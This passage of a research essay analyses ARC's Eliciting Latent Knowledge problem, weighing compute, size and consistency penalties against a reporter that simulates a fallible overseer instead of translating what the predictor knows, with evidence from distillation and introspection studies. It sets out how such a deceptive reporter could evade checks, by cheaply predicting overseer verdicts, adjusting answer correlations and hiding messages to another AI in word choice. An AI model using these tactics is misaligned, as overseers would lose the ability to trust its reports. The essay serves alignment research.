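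Some tasks that seem to need the whole predictor may also need much less. ARC considers checking a reporter's answers against one another for patterns that reveal the overseer's mistakes. To hide those patterns, a simulator would need to identify where her expectations are wrong, which seems to mean running the predictor many times. But a model only slightly better than she is would reveal many of the same mistakes. If her model of the world has size N, the better model might have size 2N, and the predictor 10^12 × N. If compute is proportional to size, a simulator that used the better model a thousand times would need 2,000N, while translation at 0.1% of the predictor's compute would need 10^9 × N, or 500,000 times as much.

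### How large a translator can get

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, raised a different problem with the claim that translation can become arbitrarily complex. If it can, no practical training process could be guaranteed to find the translator, and ELK would be insoluble. He concluded that any solution must include a reason why translation cannot get too complex.

Christiano replied that the translator can grow without limit and still be small compared with the predictor. It might always have 0.1% of the predictor's complexity, for instance, and training the two together would then be little harder than training the predictor alone. Christiano gave a tentative reason to expect some such limit. He counts the predictor as knowing a fact only if it behaves differently depending on that fact and makes better predictions as a result. On that definition, he hoped for something like

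translator ≤ the part of the predictor that uses the knowledge + a term for the human's model

This would bring the translator within the limit, but it wouldn't make training favor it. A simulator also needs resources for the human's model but may need little else, so a translator within the limit could still need more resources than the simulator at every size. The 0.1% figure leads to the same crossover as before.

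The limit also depends on a narrow definition of knowledge. Demski considered a broader one, in which a fact counts as known if a short and fast program could work it out from a record of the predictor's computation. More precisely, K + log T must be below some threshold, where K is the program's length in bits and T is its running time. This covers facts that the predictor could easily have used but did not. A later critic of Christiano's reply argued that his narrower definition leaves out questions people care about. Once a screen covers the camera, what happens behind it no longer affects the footage, so the predictor might not count as knowing whether the diamond is still there. The broader definition would include such cases if the answer were easy to work out, but the translator would then have to do calculations that the predictor never did.

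Developers might instead reduce the translator's effective complexity by using its dictionary twice. If they already have a description of how people see the world, a dictionary between that description and the predictor also contains a lot of information about the predictor, which they could leave out of the predictor's own description. Christiano and colleagues turn this into a penalty on reporters that work with many different predictors. A simulator works with any predictor that produces footage in the right format, while a translator works only with predictors that represent diamonds in the places it reads, so the simulator gets a larger penalty.

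A simulator can evade this penalty by memorizing a description of the predictor it belongs to and answering nonsensically if it finds any other. This takes many bits when the predictor is complex. But the rules of the Game of Life fit in a sentence, however large the grid, so memorizing them takes very few bits, and the dictionary can save almost none. A predictor of the real world would also need a description of the initial state, including the people in it, which could not be short. ARC doubts that this rescues the proposal but does not consider the question completely settled.

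### Training reporters one step at a time

The total penalty on the translator might not matter if developers never applied it all at once. Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel won prizes for proposals of this kind. Developers would train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and a reporter for each. They would penalize each reporter for how much it differs from the one before.

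Suppose the first translator takes 1,000 bits, a simulator takes 2,000, and each new predictor requires 300 bits of changes to the translator. By the fifth predictor, the translator takes 2,200 bits, so an ordinary penalty on size would favor the simulator from then on. A penalty on changes would favor the translator every time, because updating it takes 300 bits, while switching to a simulator might take about 2,000. If some predictors are too far apart, developers can add others between them. Alignment Research Center connects the idea with a common hope among machine learning researchers that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest because small updates are enough to preserve honesty.

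ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of making predictions. Suppose it has always forecast the Game of Life in terms of gliders and other objects, and training then adds a method that works with cells. At first the cell method might contribute 1% of each forecast, so the predictor has barely changed. But the translator needs a new dictionary for it, and adding the method more gradually doesn't make the dictionary shorter. If the dictionary takes 10,000 bits and a simulator for the new method takes 2,000, the penalty on changes is smaller for the simulator. The reporter may then translate honestly when the predictor's knowledge is in terms of objects, and simulate a person when it is in terms of cells.

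A builder could reply that the predictor may itself convert between the two methods. It might simulate most of the grid with gliders and switch to cells where it needs more detail, and the translator could reuse that conversion. ARC answers that the difficult cases are those in which translation is more complicated than either method. In those cases, the predictor would probably gain more accuracy by using the same bits to improve the new method until it replaced the old one. ARC assumes this to complete its counterexample and doesn't argue that training would usually work this way.

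### Examples that could refute either side

The sceptics argue for some of these steps and assume others. The resources needed to simulate a fixed overseer clearly do not depend on the size of the predictor, provided the simulator is given the forecast footage and doesn't have to compute it. The sceptics assume that the resources needed for translation keep growing with the predictor, which is true in the Game of Life if the patterns are irregular and hard to tell from their lookalikes. One such world is enough to refute the claim that a penalty on size or running time always selects the translator, but it does not make such demanding translation likely. Christiano and colleagues think that if a real predictor worked at the level of atoms, a suitable penalty would probably pick out the translator relatively easily. They have no equally precise example of the messier mismatches that worry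 them more.

To refute the sceptics in the worst case, a builder would need a general result, because finding one predictor whose knowledge can be translated with little compute proves little. One possibility is a proof that whatever makes a fact useful for forecasting also makes it quick to find. Christiano, speaking only for himself, put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%.

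A single counterexample could refute the claim that growing assistance keeps simulation computationally demanding. ARC's Game of Life example doesn't, because its people have fixed rules and no assistants. A suitable version would give them assistants whose computation grows with the grid and include questions on which that help changes the verdict. If a simulator could still match all the verdicts with less computation than a translator needs to match patterns of cells, assistance alone would not be enough.

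Measurements would be more informative about actual systems than either kind of example. Researchers could take models of increasing size and a fact they can check independently. For each model, they would find the smallest reporter that states the fact correctly and the smallest that reproduces the labels of an overseer who is sometimes wrong about it. If the first reporter grew in proportion to the model and the second did not, the sceptics' premise would hold for that fact, at least over the sizes tested. If the first stayed about the same size, the crossover might be too far away to matter for the systems developers are likely to build.

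## Whether a costly overseer can be predicted without running its reasoning

An overseer whose help grows with the predictor stays hard to simulate only if a simulator has to carry out the assistants' work, and it may not have to. A teacher who has marked ten thousand essays can often guess the mark from the first page. Similarly, a network trained on enough examples of a long computation and its result can learn to produce the result, or something close to it, in one step that takes little compute. Researchers call this amortized prediction. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on training models to give shorter answers, describes the compute-heavy deliberation as happening once, during training, after which a pass through the network gives a cached approximation.

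Statisticians already train networks to approximate the results of long calculations. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, trained a single network to infer hidden quantities from data under many statistical models. Its approximations were competitive with those of NUTS, a standard sampling method that does a long calculation for each new problem, and took substantially less computation per problem.

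The possibility of predicting the overseer's verdict without running its reasoning threatens every proposal that relies on that reasoning taking a lot of compute. Training scores a reporter on its verdict, which may be a single "yes" or "no", and not on how it got there. Penalizing the compute used to answer doesn't help much if the reporter has a good shortcut, because the compute needed to find the shortcut is spent during training.

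### A million to one

Suppose the overseer and her assistants use 1,000 runs of the predictor to produce one label, and that translating an answer from the predictor's finished state takes 0.001 of a run. The overseer then uses a million times as much computation as the translator:

1,000 / 0.001 = 1,000,000

If the labels are perfect, the translator and the simulator both match all of them, and training favors whichever uses less computation. For the simulator to be favored, its shortcut must therefore use less than a millionth of the computation of the reasoning it replaces. A shortcut that condensed the whole consultation into a single run would use a thousandth of that computation, which is still 1,000 times as much as translating.

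The margin shrinks quickly if the labels contain mistakes that a simulator can predict. Suppose the overseer is predictably wrong on 1% of training questions, and loss is the share of labels a reporter fails to match. The translator's total of loss plus penalty is then 0.01 + 0.001λ, where λ is now the penalty for one run of the predictor. A shortcut that matches every label has a lower total if its penalty is below that.

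| Penalty per run (λ) | Translator's total | Shortcut wins if it costs less than | Speed-up the shortcut needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01002 | 0.5 runs | about 2,000 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 runs | about 91,000 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.0011 runs | about 910,000 |

Developers could raise λ until the required speed-up was close to a million again, but a high λ also makes accuracy less important. At λ = 100, a reporter that used only a few features of the footage, took a hundred-thousandth of a run and got 10% of the labels wrong would have a total of 0.101, lower than the translator's 0.11. So λ has to be high enough to exclude clever shortcuts but low enough that crude ones don't beat the translator.

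The calculation also counts only the computation a reporter adds to the predictor. If the predictor's training data included transcripts of earlier consultations, it may already forecast the overseer's verdict as a step in forecasting other things. A simulator could then read off the verdict with about as little computation as the translator needs to read off the truth, and the million-fold ratio would offer no protection.

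### Amplification needs the shortcut to work

These shortcuts are awkward for supporters of amplification, because their training method depends on them. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start with an agent that answers at random. A human answers questions with the help of several copies of the agent, and the developers train the agent to predict the combined answer by itself, a step now usually called distillation. This makes the agent a slightly better assistant, which helps the human produce better answers for the next round of training. If all goes well, the agent ends up approximating an exponentially large team of people. The researchers expected it to do this by some procedure of its own, without reproducing how the team divided the work.

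They tested the method on five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. In one, the agent saw a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item and had to say where a given item would end up after the rule was applied as many as 63 times. Following the rule step by step would take up to 63 lookups. The team instead halved the problem. To find where 62 applications lead, it asked where 31 lead, and then where another 31 lead from there. The agent learned to name the end point directly.

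Each team answer took between 3 and 10 calls to the agent and to a model that imitated the human, so one round of distillation compressed at most about ten calls into one. This compression multiplies over rounds, so three rounds at ten calls each would compress 1,000 calls into one, and seven rounds at three calls each would compress about 2,200. Errors also accumulate. The agent was always less accurate than the team it imitated, and the team was slightly less accurate on each harder level of questions than the agent had been on the level below, because it needed several correct replies at once.

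This task also shows that the length of an overseer's procedure can be a misleading measure of how hard she is to predict. Someone who works out where every item goes after two applications, then after four, and so on, reaches 32 applications in five doublings. Training can find shortcuts like this without anyone noticing.

Amplification's supporters want distillation to succeed, since a model that needed 1,000 runs per answer would be impractical. But an agent that reproduces the team's verdicts, including its mistakes, is an overseer simulator. Supporters therefore need a distilled agent that is good enough to use but takes too much computation to beat translation. Both are possible in the example because the agent can use a whole run, which is 1,000 times the computation the translator uses. If translation took a tenth of a run, the agent would use only ten times as much.

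### What fits into one pass

The best-known measurement of a distilled search comes from Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, searching through 1,600 simulated continuations before each move, and DeepMind trained its network to predict the moves that the search preferred. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports Elo ratings of 5,185 for the full program and 3,055 for the network alone, choosing its moves without any search. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone should win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

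The network alone lost nearly all of its games to the search it was trained to imitate. But it was rated within 100 points of the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which did use search. Amortization had captured a great deal of Go skill in a single pass. The ratings don't measure how often the network and the search would have picked the same move, which is what matters for a reporter that has to match labels. A player can agree with a stronger one on most moves and still lose every game because of the few on which they differ.

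Language models provide newer evidence, because experimenters can make them answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a post from December 2025, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 this way on fairly easy competition math problems. The model solved 45% of them, and 51% when the prompt also contained meaningless filler, such as a line of counting. Filler gives the network more positions at which to compute before it has to answer. Models released before 2024 gained nothing from it, so the amount of reasoning that models can do without writing it out has been growing.

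A model seems to have much more trouble predicting how a long piece of reasoning will unfold. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether a model's internal state at the start of its written reasoning predicts how long the reasoning will be. On most tasks the correlation was unstable and often low. It was high on two tasks where the length of the reasoning is roughly proportional to the length of the input, so the model could estimate it from the size of the question. The models did badly on a task that has no such cue, where the length depends on the path between two points in a graph. An overseer's verdict may be easier to predict than the length of her deliberation, but these results are what we would expect of amortized prediction, which works where some surface feature tracks the answer.

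A single pass through a model can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a measure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2026, which is the length of the longest chain of computation in a model that never passes through something people can read, such as written reasoning. For example, two overseers might use the same amount of compute by each running a 100-layer network 1,000 times. If the first asks 1,000 assistants the same question separately and counts the votes, her longest chain is little more than 100 layers. If the second bases each new question on the last reply, her chain is 100,000 layers long. A single pass might well match the first overseer's verdict with one good guess, but it cannot reproduce the second overseer if her reasoning has no shorter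 equivalent. Architectures that let models reason for longer without writing anything down would weaken this protection.

All of these measurements allow the shortcut at least one complete run. They suggest that a thousand-fold reduction in computation is often achievable with some loss of accuracy. They provide little evidence about the further factor of 1,000 that the example requires, except where the predictor has already done most of the computation.

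### Models that predict themselves

If the overseer consults copies of the model, a simulator has to predict what the model itself would say. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) measured how well models do this. They asked a model questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" about a prompt it had not answered, without letting it write out any reasoning. They fine-tuned each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, fine-tuned a different model on the same examples, and compared the two on new tasks. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time.

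Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, with some layers working out the answer it would give and later layers extracting the second character. If so, a model can fit a very short consultation with a copy of itself, plus a step of processing, into one run. It gets the character right about half the time, which is far better than chance because there are many possible second characters.

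A model's skill at predicting itself also carries over when its behaviour changes. Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 samples of another model's behaviour, without asking it any further questions about itself. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. If an overseer upgrades her assistants to stay ahead of a simulator, and those assistants are copies of the model in training, the upgrade may also improve the simulator's shortcut.

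The method failed on longer answers. When asked for the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their reply, the models did no better than always guessing the most common response. Binder and colleagues think that such responses probably don't fit into one pass. This is the most direct evidence in favour of overseers who hold long consultations, though it comes from 2024 models.

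Self-prediction experiments also bear on how much work translation takes, because a reporter has to read the predictor's internal state to report the information in it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe such states. The models had to predict how the output of a target model, Qwen3-8B, would change if part of its internal state were replaced with the state from a different prompt, and whether removing a hint from a question would change the target model's answer. A copy of Qwen trained on these tasks gave exactly the right explanation 64.0% of the time on the first and 83.4% on the second. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same examples, scored 54.1% and 58.1%. Qwen without the training scored 5.0% and 8.9%.

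Experimenters normally find these answers by making the change and running the model again. The trained explainer predicts the outcome without the rerun, so this is a case of amortized prediction, with an interpretability procedure as the costly overseer. In a third task, the explainer described what kind of text activates a given feature inside Llama-3.1-8B. Its descriptions predicted the activations slightly better than the labels it was trained on, with a correlation of about 0.45 against 0.43. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the labels. A model can evidently learn to predict a procedure's results without copying all of its errors, at least when the errors are random.

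The self-explainer also needed few labels. With 1,024 examples per layer, 0.8% of the full set, Llama reached 71% of its eventual score when a language model judged its feature descriptions. Qwen, explaining the same Llama features, reached 35% of its eventual score. Needing fewer labels lets an overseer with a limited budget use more runs on each one.

A different model can have the same advantage. Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, described the features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, scoring 77.0 against 76.2. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 after the researchers trained a component to align its internal representations with the smaller model's. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes models' advantage in modeling themselves to their access to their own learned abstractions, and notes that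 experiments in the field don't show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) adds that if two models had different training data, one might predict itself better just because the two differ. The explanation matters less for a reporter than the fact that shared representations make reading easier, since ARC's design attaches the reporter to the predictor anyway.

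Later results conflict:

- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations written by outside models did, even stronger ones. This held for every family of models tested, including Gemma 3, which doesn't produce a reasoning trace that could give it an unfair advantage.
- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model learned about itself and about the other, and the outsider did as well as the insider in both cases.
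- Binder and colleagues themselves found no advantage when models had to predict whether they would give in to hints or to a follow-up like "Are you sure?" Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama 76.5% of the time.

The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) judges the evidence on privileged access mixed overall.

Most of these studies compare the accuracy of two models of similar size, each of which uses at least one full run. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue for a definition that includes computation, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. They tested whether four models from OpenAI and Google could tell their own temperature, a setting that controls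 how random the generated text is. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a crazy sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that a linear probe on the input embeddings did as well as the model on the self-report tests it examines. The embeddings are the numbers that represent the words of the prompt before the network processes them, and a linear probe just takes a weighted sum of them. Tasks that seemed to require a look inside a large network needed only a tiny fraction of the computation in one run. This is a worse result for anyone who hopes that verdicts take a lot of computation to predict, because savings of that size would easily exceed the million-fold ratio. Such shortcuts exist when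 the wording of a question gives away the answer, so the result depends as much on how people write test questions as on what networks can do.

No experiment here compares the two reporters directly. When Li and colleagues trained models to predict the effect of a changed internal state or a removed hint, the labels came from running the target model, so there was no mistaken overseer to imitate. The labels for the feature descriptions did contain errors, but the researchers did not compare the computation needed to copy those errors with the computation needed to describe the features correctly. A full-sized network also needs a run for each piece of text it writes in a description, so nothing here shows that translation could take as little as 0.001 of a run. That figure remains an assumption about how conveniently the predictor stores what it knows.

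### Putting the labels where shortcuts fail

The main reply to the threat of amortized prediction is that a guess learned from ordinary cases will be wrong on unusual ones, and that developers choose the cases. Suppose long consultations confirm the overseer's first impression of the footage on 99.9% of plans. A shortcut that predicts only her first impression gets ten labels wrong on 10,000 randomly chosen plans. At λ = 100 and with perfect labels, the translator is penalized 0.1 for computation, while the shortcut is penalized 0.001 for mistakes and almost nothing for computation, so training selects the shortcut.

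If the developers find plans on which the consultation overturns the first impression and make these half of the training set, the shortcut gets 5,000 labels wrong. Its loss rises to 0.5, so training clearly favors the translator.

A simulator could guess most answers and run the full consultation only when it had to. In ARC's report, Christiano and colleagues describe such a reporter, which uses something like a coarser, faster model of the world and stops when further thought isn't worth the computation. But whether the simulator uses less computation than the translator depends on its average over all questions, as in Christiano's two-process scheme. If the consultation takes 1,000 runs and the translator takes 0.001, the simulator can consult on at most one question in a million without using more computation than the translator, and here it would need to consult on half of them.

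The reply's weakest point is that labels on rare cases also teach the network about those cases. If plans that overturn a first impression come in twenty kinds, such as looped footage and fake diamonds, a network can learn a cue for each and go back to guessing. The developers' approach keeps working only if new kinds keep turning up. Ko and Domke give the developers some encouragement, reporting that existing amortized methods usually cover one statistical model or a restricted family and often need retraining to extend to new families. But their own network was designed to cover a much wider range, and it largely worked on their benchmarks. Similarly, the models that Binder and colleagues trained to predict themselves improved on a closely related test outside the training set but showed no consistent improvement on less similar tests. Shortcuts spread to similar cases and then stop, and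 how far they spread probably depends on the amount of training.

Choosing better questions is also not enough by itself, because Friedl and colleagues' theorem applies to any training that depends only on the agent's behaviour. The theorem no longer applies if developers add a penalty on computation, but the penalty does not guarantee an honest reporter.

A shortcut may also contain the translator. When the overseer is almost always right, the way to predict her with the least computation could be to read off the truth and then adjust for the few situations in which she would be fooled. Training would keep these adjustments if the labels were imperfect, but with perfect labels they use computation and gain nothing on the training set, so a penalty on computation should remove them. Christiano and colleagues would still count it as progress to show that translating is a useful part of the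 best reporter, because they think the hardest part of the problem is finding any training question to which translation is the answer. A reader of ARC's report considered another mixture, a reporter that translates when questions are hard and relies on a less compute-intensive model when it is confident that this model understands everything relevant. The reader thought this reporter would be acceptable, which is true provided its confidence is justified on questions that no one has checked.

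### Compressing the reporter into a small model

If a large system's reasoning is hard to imitate with much less compute, developers could make that difficulty part of the training objective, as one participant in ARC's contest proposed in the comments on the report. The large model would get an extra component that builds a much smaller model to do the same forecasting and reporting. In each round of training, the large model could revise the small one, and the large model's loss would depend partly on how well the previous round's small model had performed. The developers would keep the small model small enough to be confident that it was significantly less intelligent than the supervisor, who might have AI help.

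A large model that simulates the supervisor would tend to build a small model that does the same. The proposer expected this small simulator to do badly because it would have to reproduce the reasoning of something larger than itself, which should be much harder than reasoning about the world and translating the result. A large translator would only have to compress what it had already built. The large simulator might get around this by building a small model that works on entirely different principles, such as a small translator. The proposer hoped that this would be harder for the simulator than compressing its own method, so that the penalty would still favour the large translator.

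The proposer saw that this could fail because a small model may be able to imitate the supervisor fairly easily. ARC thought its existing counterexamples already covered the idea. If simulating the supervisor takes less computation and fewer parameters than translating, a small model will find translation harder, and the penalty will favour the wrong reporter. The Go ratings can be used to support either side. The distilled network was much weaker than the search, as the proposal requires, but much stronger than one would expect from a program that never looked ahead.

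A small translator would also miss the sophisticated tampering, because it can only report what a small predictor has worked out. The proposal therefore depends on which reporter loses more accuracy on the training questions. If those questions are mostly easy, a small simulator working from first impressions will lose very little, so the scheme needs the same concentrated labels as the plain penalty on computation. On difficult plans, a small simulator would have to compress an overseer's long consultation, while a small translator would have to compress a predictor that saw through the tampering. Nobody has an argument that compressing the predictor is always easier.

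A related set of prize-winning contest entries would compress the information passed to the reporter. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, among others, proposed training another model to reduce the predictor's state to a summary detailed enough to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the footage. A simulator needs the footage to work out what the overseer would see, so the summary should degrade its answers more than a translator's.

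The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then proposed a new counterexample, in which the compressing model could itself simulate the human, work out how likely she would consider each set of answers, and use those probabilities to encode the answers as briefly as possible. This would leave out everything that means nothing to a person and would reproduce her mistakes. In theory, it beats any summary that a translator could use. But the simplest version has to enumerate every possible world to find the probabilities, and ARC was unsure whether any feasible computation could approximate it. ARC accepted that the proposal makes a bad reporter's job harder. In practice, it expected the best compressor to do something like translating in some places and something more like imitating a person in others.

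## Whether questions can be made hard for a simulator and easy for an honest reporter

A penalty on computation can select the translator only if the training questions force a simulator into a long search whose result the translator can look up. Whoever writes the labels must also already know the answers.

### Secrets the questioner already holds

The vault's operator can supply questions that are hard for a simulator and easy for an honest reporter. She knows which of the hundred vulnerabilities she used to hack the camera, while a simulator of even an ideal observer has to test them one by one.

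A hundred possible ways of tampering are too few to make simulation harder than translation. With the same invented figures as before, translation uses 10^9 operations and testing one way of tampering uses 10,000. A simulator can then test all hundred in a million operations, a thousandth of what the translator uses. The operator can lengthen the search by chaining hacks so that an observer can confirm the tampering only by testing the whole correct combination. Each extra hack multiplies the number of possibilities by 100 but adds only a little to her work.

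| Hacks in the chain | Possible chains | Operations to test them all | Reporter that needs less computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10^6 | Simulator |
| 2 | 10^4 | 10^8 | Simulator |
| 3 | 10^6 | 10^10 | Translator |
| 4 | 10^8 | 10^12 | Translator, if the predictor can just manage the search |
| 5 | 10^10 | 10^14 | Neither finds the answer |

With five hacks, the search takes a hundred times the predictor's whole computation. Unless the predictor has a better method, it can't work out what the operator did, so the translator has nothing to report and training favours whichever reporter guesses with the least computation. A useful question therefore takes more computation to simulate than translation does, but less than the predictor has available. Here that range spans a factor of 1,000. It moves up as the predictor grows, so developers would have to write harder questions for every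 new model. They would also have to rule out shortcuts. If an observer could test each hack separately, a chain of three would take 300 tests instead of a million.

In the extreme case, the operator encrypts a sentence with a 128-bit key and asks what it said. She knows the answer, while a simulator might have to try about 3 × 10^38 keys. But the predictor can't break the encryption either, so the translator can't answer. The question would help only if the predictor had learned the sentence in some way that a simulator could not copy. ARC therefore accepts that the world contains inference problems of unlimited difficulty, but doubts that they give the translator any extra correct answers.

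Developers need a problem that the predictor already has to solve to make its forecast. ARC had no general method for producing such problems and expected to rely on highly skilled labellers to invent them case by case. It still found this approach more promising than its earlier ones, because it could not rule out that some clever dataset would give the translator a large enough advantage.

### Answers that have to fit together

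Developers can also compare a reporter's answers across many inputs. Two plans might involve almost the same actions and footage, except that one leaves visible signs of tampering. A reporter that mentions tampering only where a person could see it may be simulating the overseer.

Sam Marks proposed a version of this idea that won a prize in a contest run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A robber puts up a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond still in place. In successive attempts the screen goes up in 1 second, 0.5 seconds, 0.25 seconds and so on. By the tenth attempt it takes about 2 milliseconds and fits between two camera frames. A translator reports much the same theft every time. A simulator says that the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts and safe in the tenth, although the world has hardly changed. Developers could penalize such jumps. ARC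 replied that this requires a definition of a small change in the world, and that the predictor's internal state is a poor guide. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes what the sentence describes.

In ARC's most detailed example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. Across some set of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. Some plans also have a feature X, such as repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory. People can notice X but think it means nothing, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1% for plans with X. The predictor puts it at 49%, because it accounts for how repeated reads can corrupt neighbouring memory and eventually the camera.

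Suppose there are 1,000 plans with feature X, and the forecast footage shows the diamond in place for about 495 of them, when people would have expected about 20. A simulator reasons about each of these 495 pieces of footage as a person would. A person would think tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations, so the simulator reports each in about half of the cases. It hardly ever reports both, because either one is enough to explain the footage.

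| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6% |

In 1,000 plans, two independent events with the simulator's frequencies would occur together about 62 times, but the simulator reports both only two or three times. (ARC's 0.5% figure for "both" is a share of only the plans where the diamond looks safe.) No single answer is unreasonable by human standards. The negative correlation appears because the simulator explains the predictor's footage with a model that gave that footage low probability.

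To penalize this pattern, developers could run the predictor on many plans with feature X and check whether the diamond looks safe more or less often than people expect. If it looks safe more often, a simulator's answers will be too negatively correlated, and if it looks safe less often, they will be too positively correlated. In practice the two events might not be independent, since a vault that uses its resources to tamper may have none left for defence, but the simulator's correlation would still be more negative than the translator's.

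### How a simulator could keep its story straight

ARC then described a reporter that would pass this check. It starts with the answers a simulator would give, then looks for a feature of the current plan, such as X, and a pair of claims, such as "there was tampering" and "the diamond is safe", whose correlation would reveal a simulator. It shifts its answers to counteract that correlation while keeping them compatible with the footage, and repeats this for enough features to lower its penalty.

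Most of this work depends only on the human's model, so it doesn't grow with the predictor. The exception is finding out which way people are wrong about X. As shown earlier, a model only a little better than the human's may be enough for that, because the simulator needs only the direction of the error. For example, if people estimate a 2% chance that X makes the diamond look safe and the true chance is 50%, a model that estimates 10% is still far off, but it shows that the human estimate is too low.

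The check works if every intermediate model small enough for the simulator to run fails to capture the effect of X. In the earlier figures, the human's model had size N and translation took 10^9 × N operations. A simulator could run an intermediate model 1,000 times, each of size 10^6 × N, and use no more computation than the translator. The check would then favour honesty only for features whose meaning a model a million times larger than the human's does not capture. A simulator using an intermediate model might even look more consistent than the translator, because it can overcorrect, and ARC had little idea whether that was a fatal problem.

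Half of the winning contest entries used consistency for another purpose. They proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A simulator's answers should be less useful for this, but it could hide messages to the second AI in them, for example through its choice of words. The entrants proposed limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other, which makes hidden messages much harder to compute. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter's other answers don't constrain what it says about some facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers can avoid questions about the moon, but when tampering is plausible, a reporter could also say either that it happened or that it didn't without contradicting its other answers.

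ARC was most excited about the vaguer idea of examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to still be there after 11. A translator's answers might follow this pattern because the predictor strongly connects the two facts. A simulator's answers follow it because the simulator searches for stories that people find plausible. If developers could trace the explanation for this consistency, cheating would be harder for a simulator, but ARC could not define what counts as such an explanation.

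### Witnesses in separate rooms

ARC's hope that many inputs could defeat a simulator comes partly from a result in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. A lone prover can work out its most convincing replies using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so it cannot reliably convince the verifier of claims too hard to settle with that much memory.

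With two provers who cannot communicate, honesty is the best strategy for a much wider class of problems. The verifier questions them separately, and neither knows what the other is asked. To pass off a false claim, they need answers that hold up under every combination of questions, and in general they cannot find such answers even in exponential time.

A reporter under consistency checks is in a similar position if it answers questions about each input without knowing which other inputs developers will compare its answers across. There are about 3 × 10^53 ways to choose ten inputs from a million, so it cannot prepare for each group individually.

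In the mathematical setting, the verifier's questions are designed so that a false story can pass only by luck, but ARC suspects that some false story can always pass a human's checks. Otherwise, consistency alone would determine the truth, whereas people choose between consistent accounts partly by preferring simple ones that have worked before. The approach could still work if finding a false story takes more computation than translating. ARC thought this was probably false for some predictors, but called its own argument very far from watertight.

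### When translating is only part of the cheapest reporter

Christiano and colleagues would settle for the reporter that needs the least computation containing a translator, even if it sometimes ignores what the translator found. The reporter that answers as soon as the robber disables the camera might be an example, combining a translator with a time-saving rule for when to stop.

If developers knew the rule, they could search for a translator that scored well when combined with it, and then remove the rule. The penalty would prevent the search from returning a simulator because, by assumption, translation is part of the best strategy. But in general nobody knows which rules a reporter will learn, since those rules depend on the predictor, the data and the people who write the labels.

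ARC suggested finding the time-saving rules by imitative generalization, which searches for a description that helps people make good predictions. Here the person, with AI help, would try to score as well as possible in the penalized training game, and the search would find the information that helped her most. That information should include both the time-saving rules and a way to translate. Developers could then ask her to stop playing the game and use the same information to answer truthfully.

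This requires the search to discover such strategies at least as well as ordinary training does. Human judgment about what is plausible might help, but putting the strategies in a form that a person can use may take more computation than leaving them inside a network. ARC estimated a less than 50% chance that it could improve its penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to contain a translator. The whole plan must be less likely to succeed than that, because the extraction also has to work.

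### Training on agreement instead of labels

Researchers have recently tested a simpler use of consistency in language models. They drop the overseer's labels and train the model on answers that are consistent with each other, so the training objective contains no overseer verdicts for the model to predict.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called internal coherence maximization. A pretrained model receives examples without labels and searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

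score = α × Σ log P(label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions

P is the probability the model gives each label after seeing the others, and α sets the weight of this term, which rewards labels that seem to follow a single rule. The second term stops the model from, for example, marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or revises one at a time.

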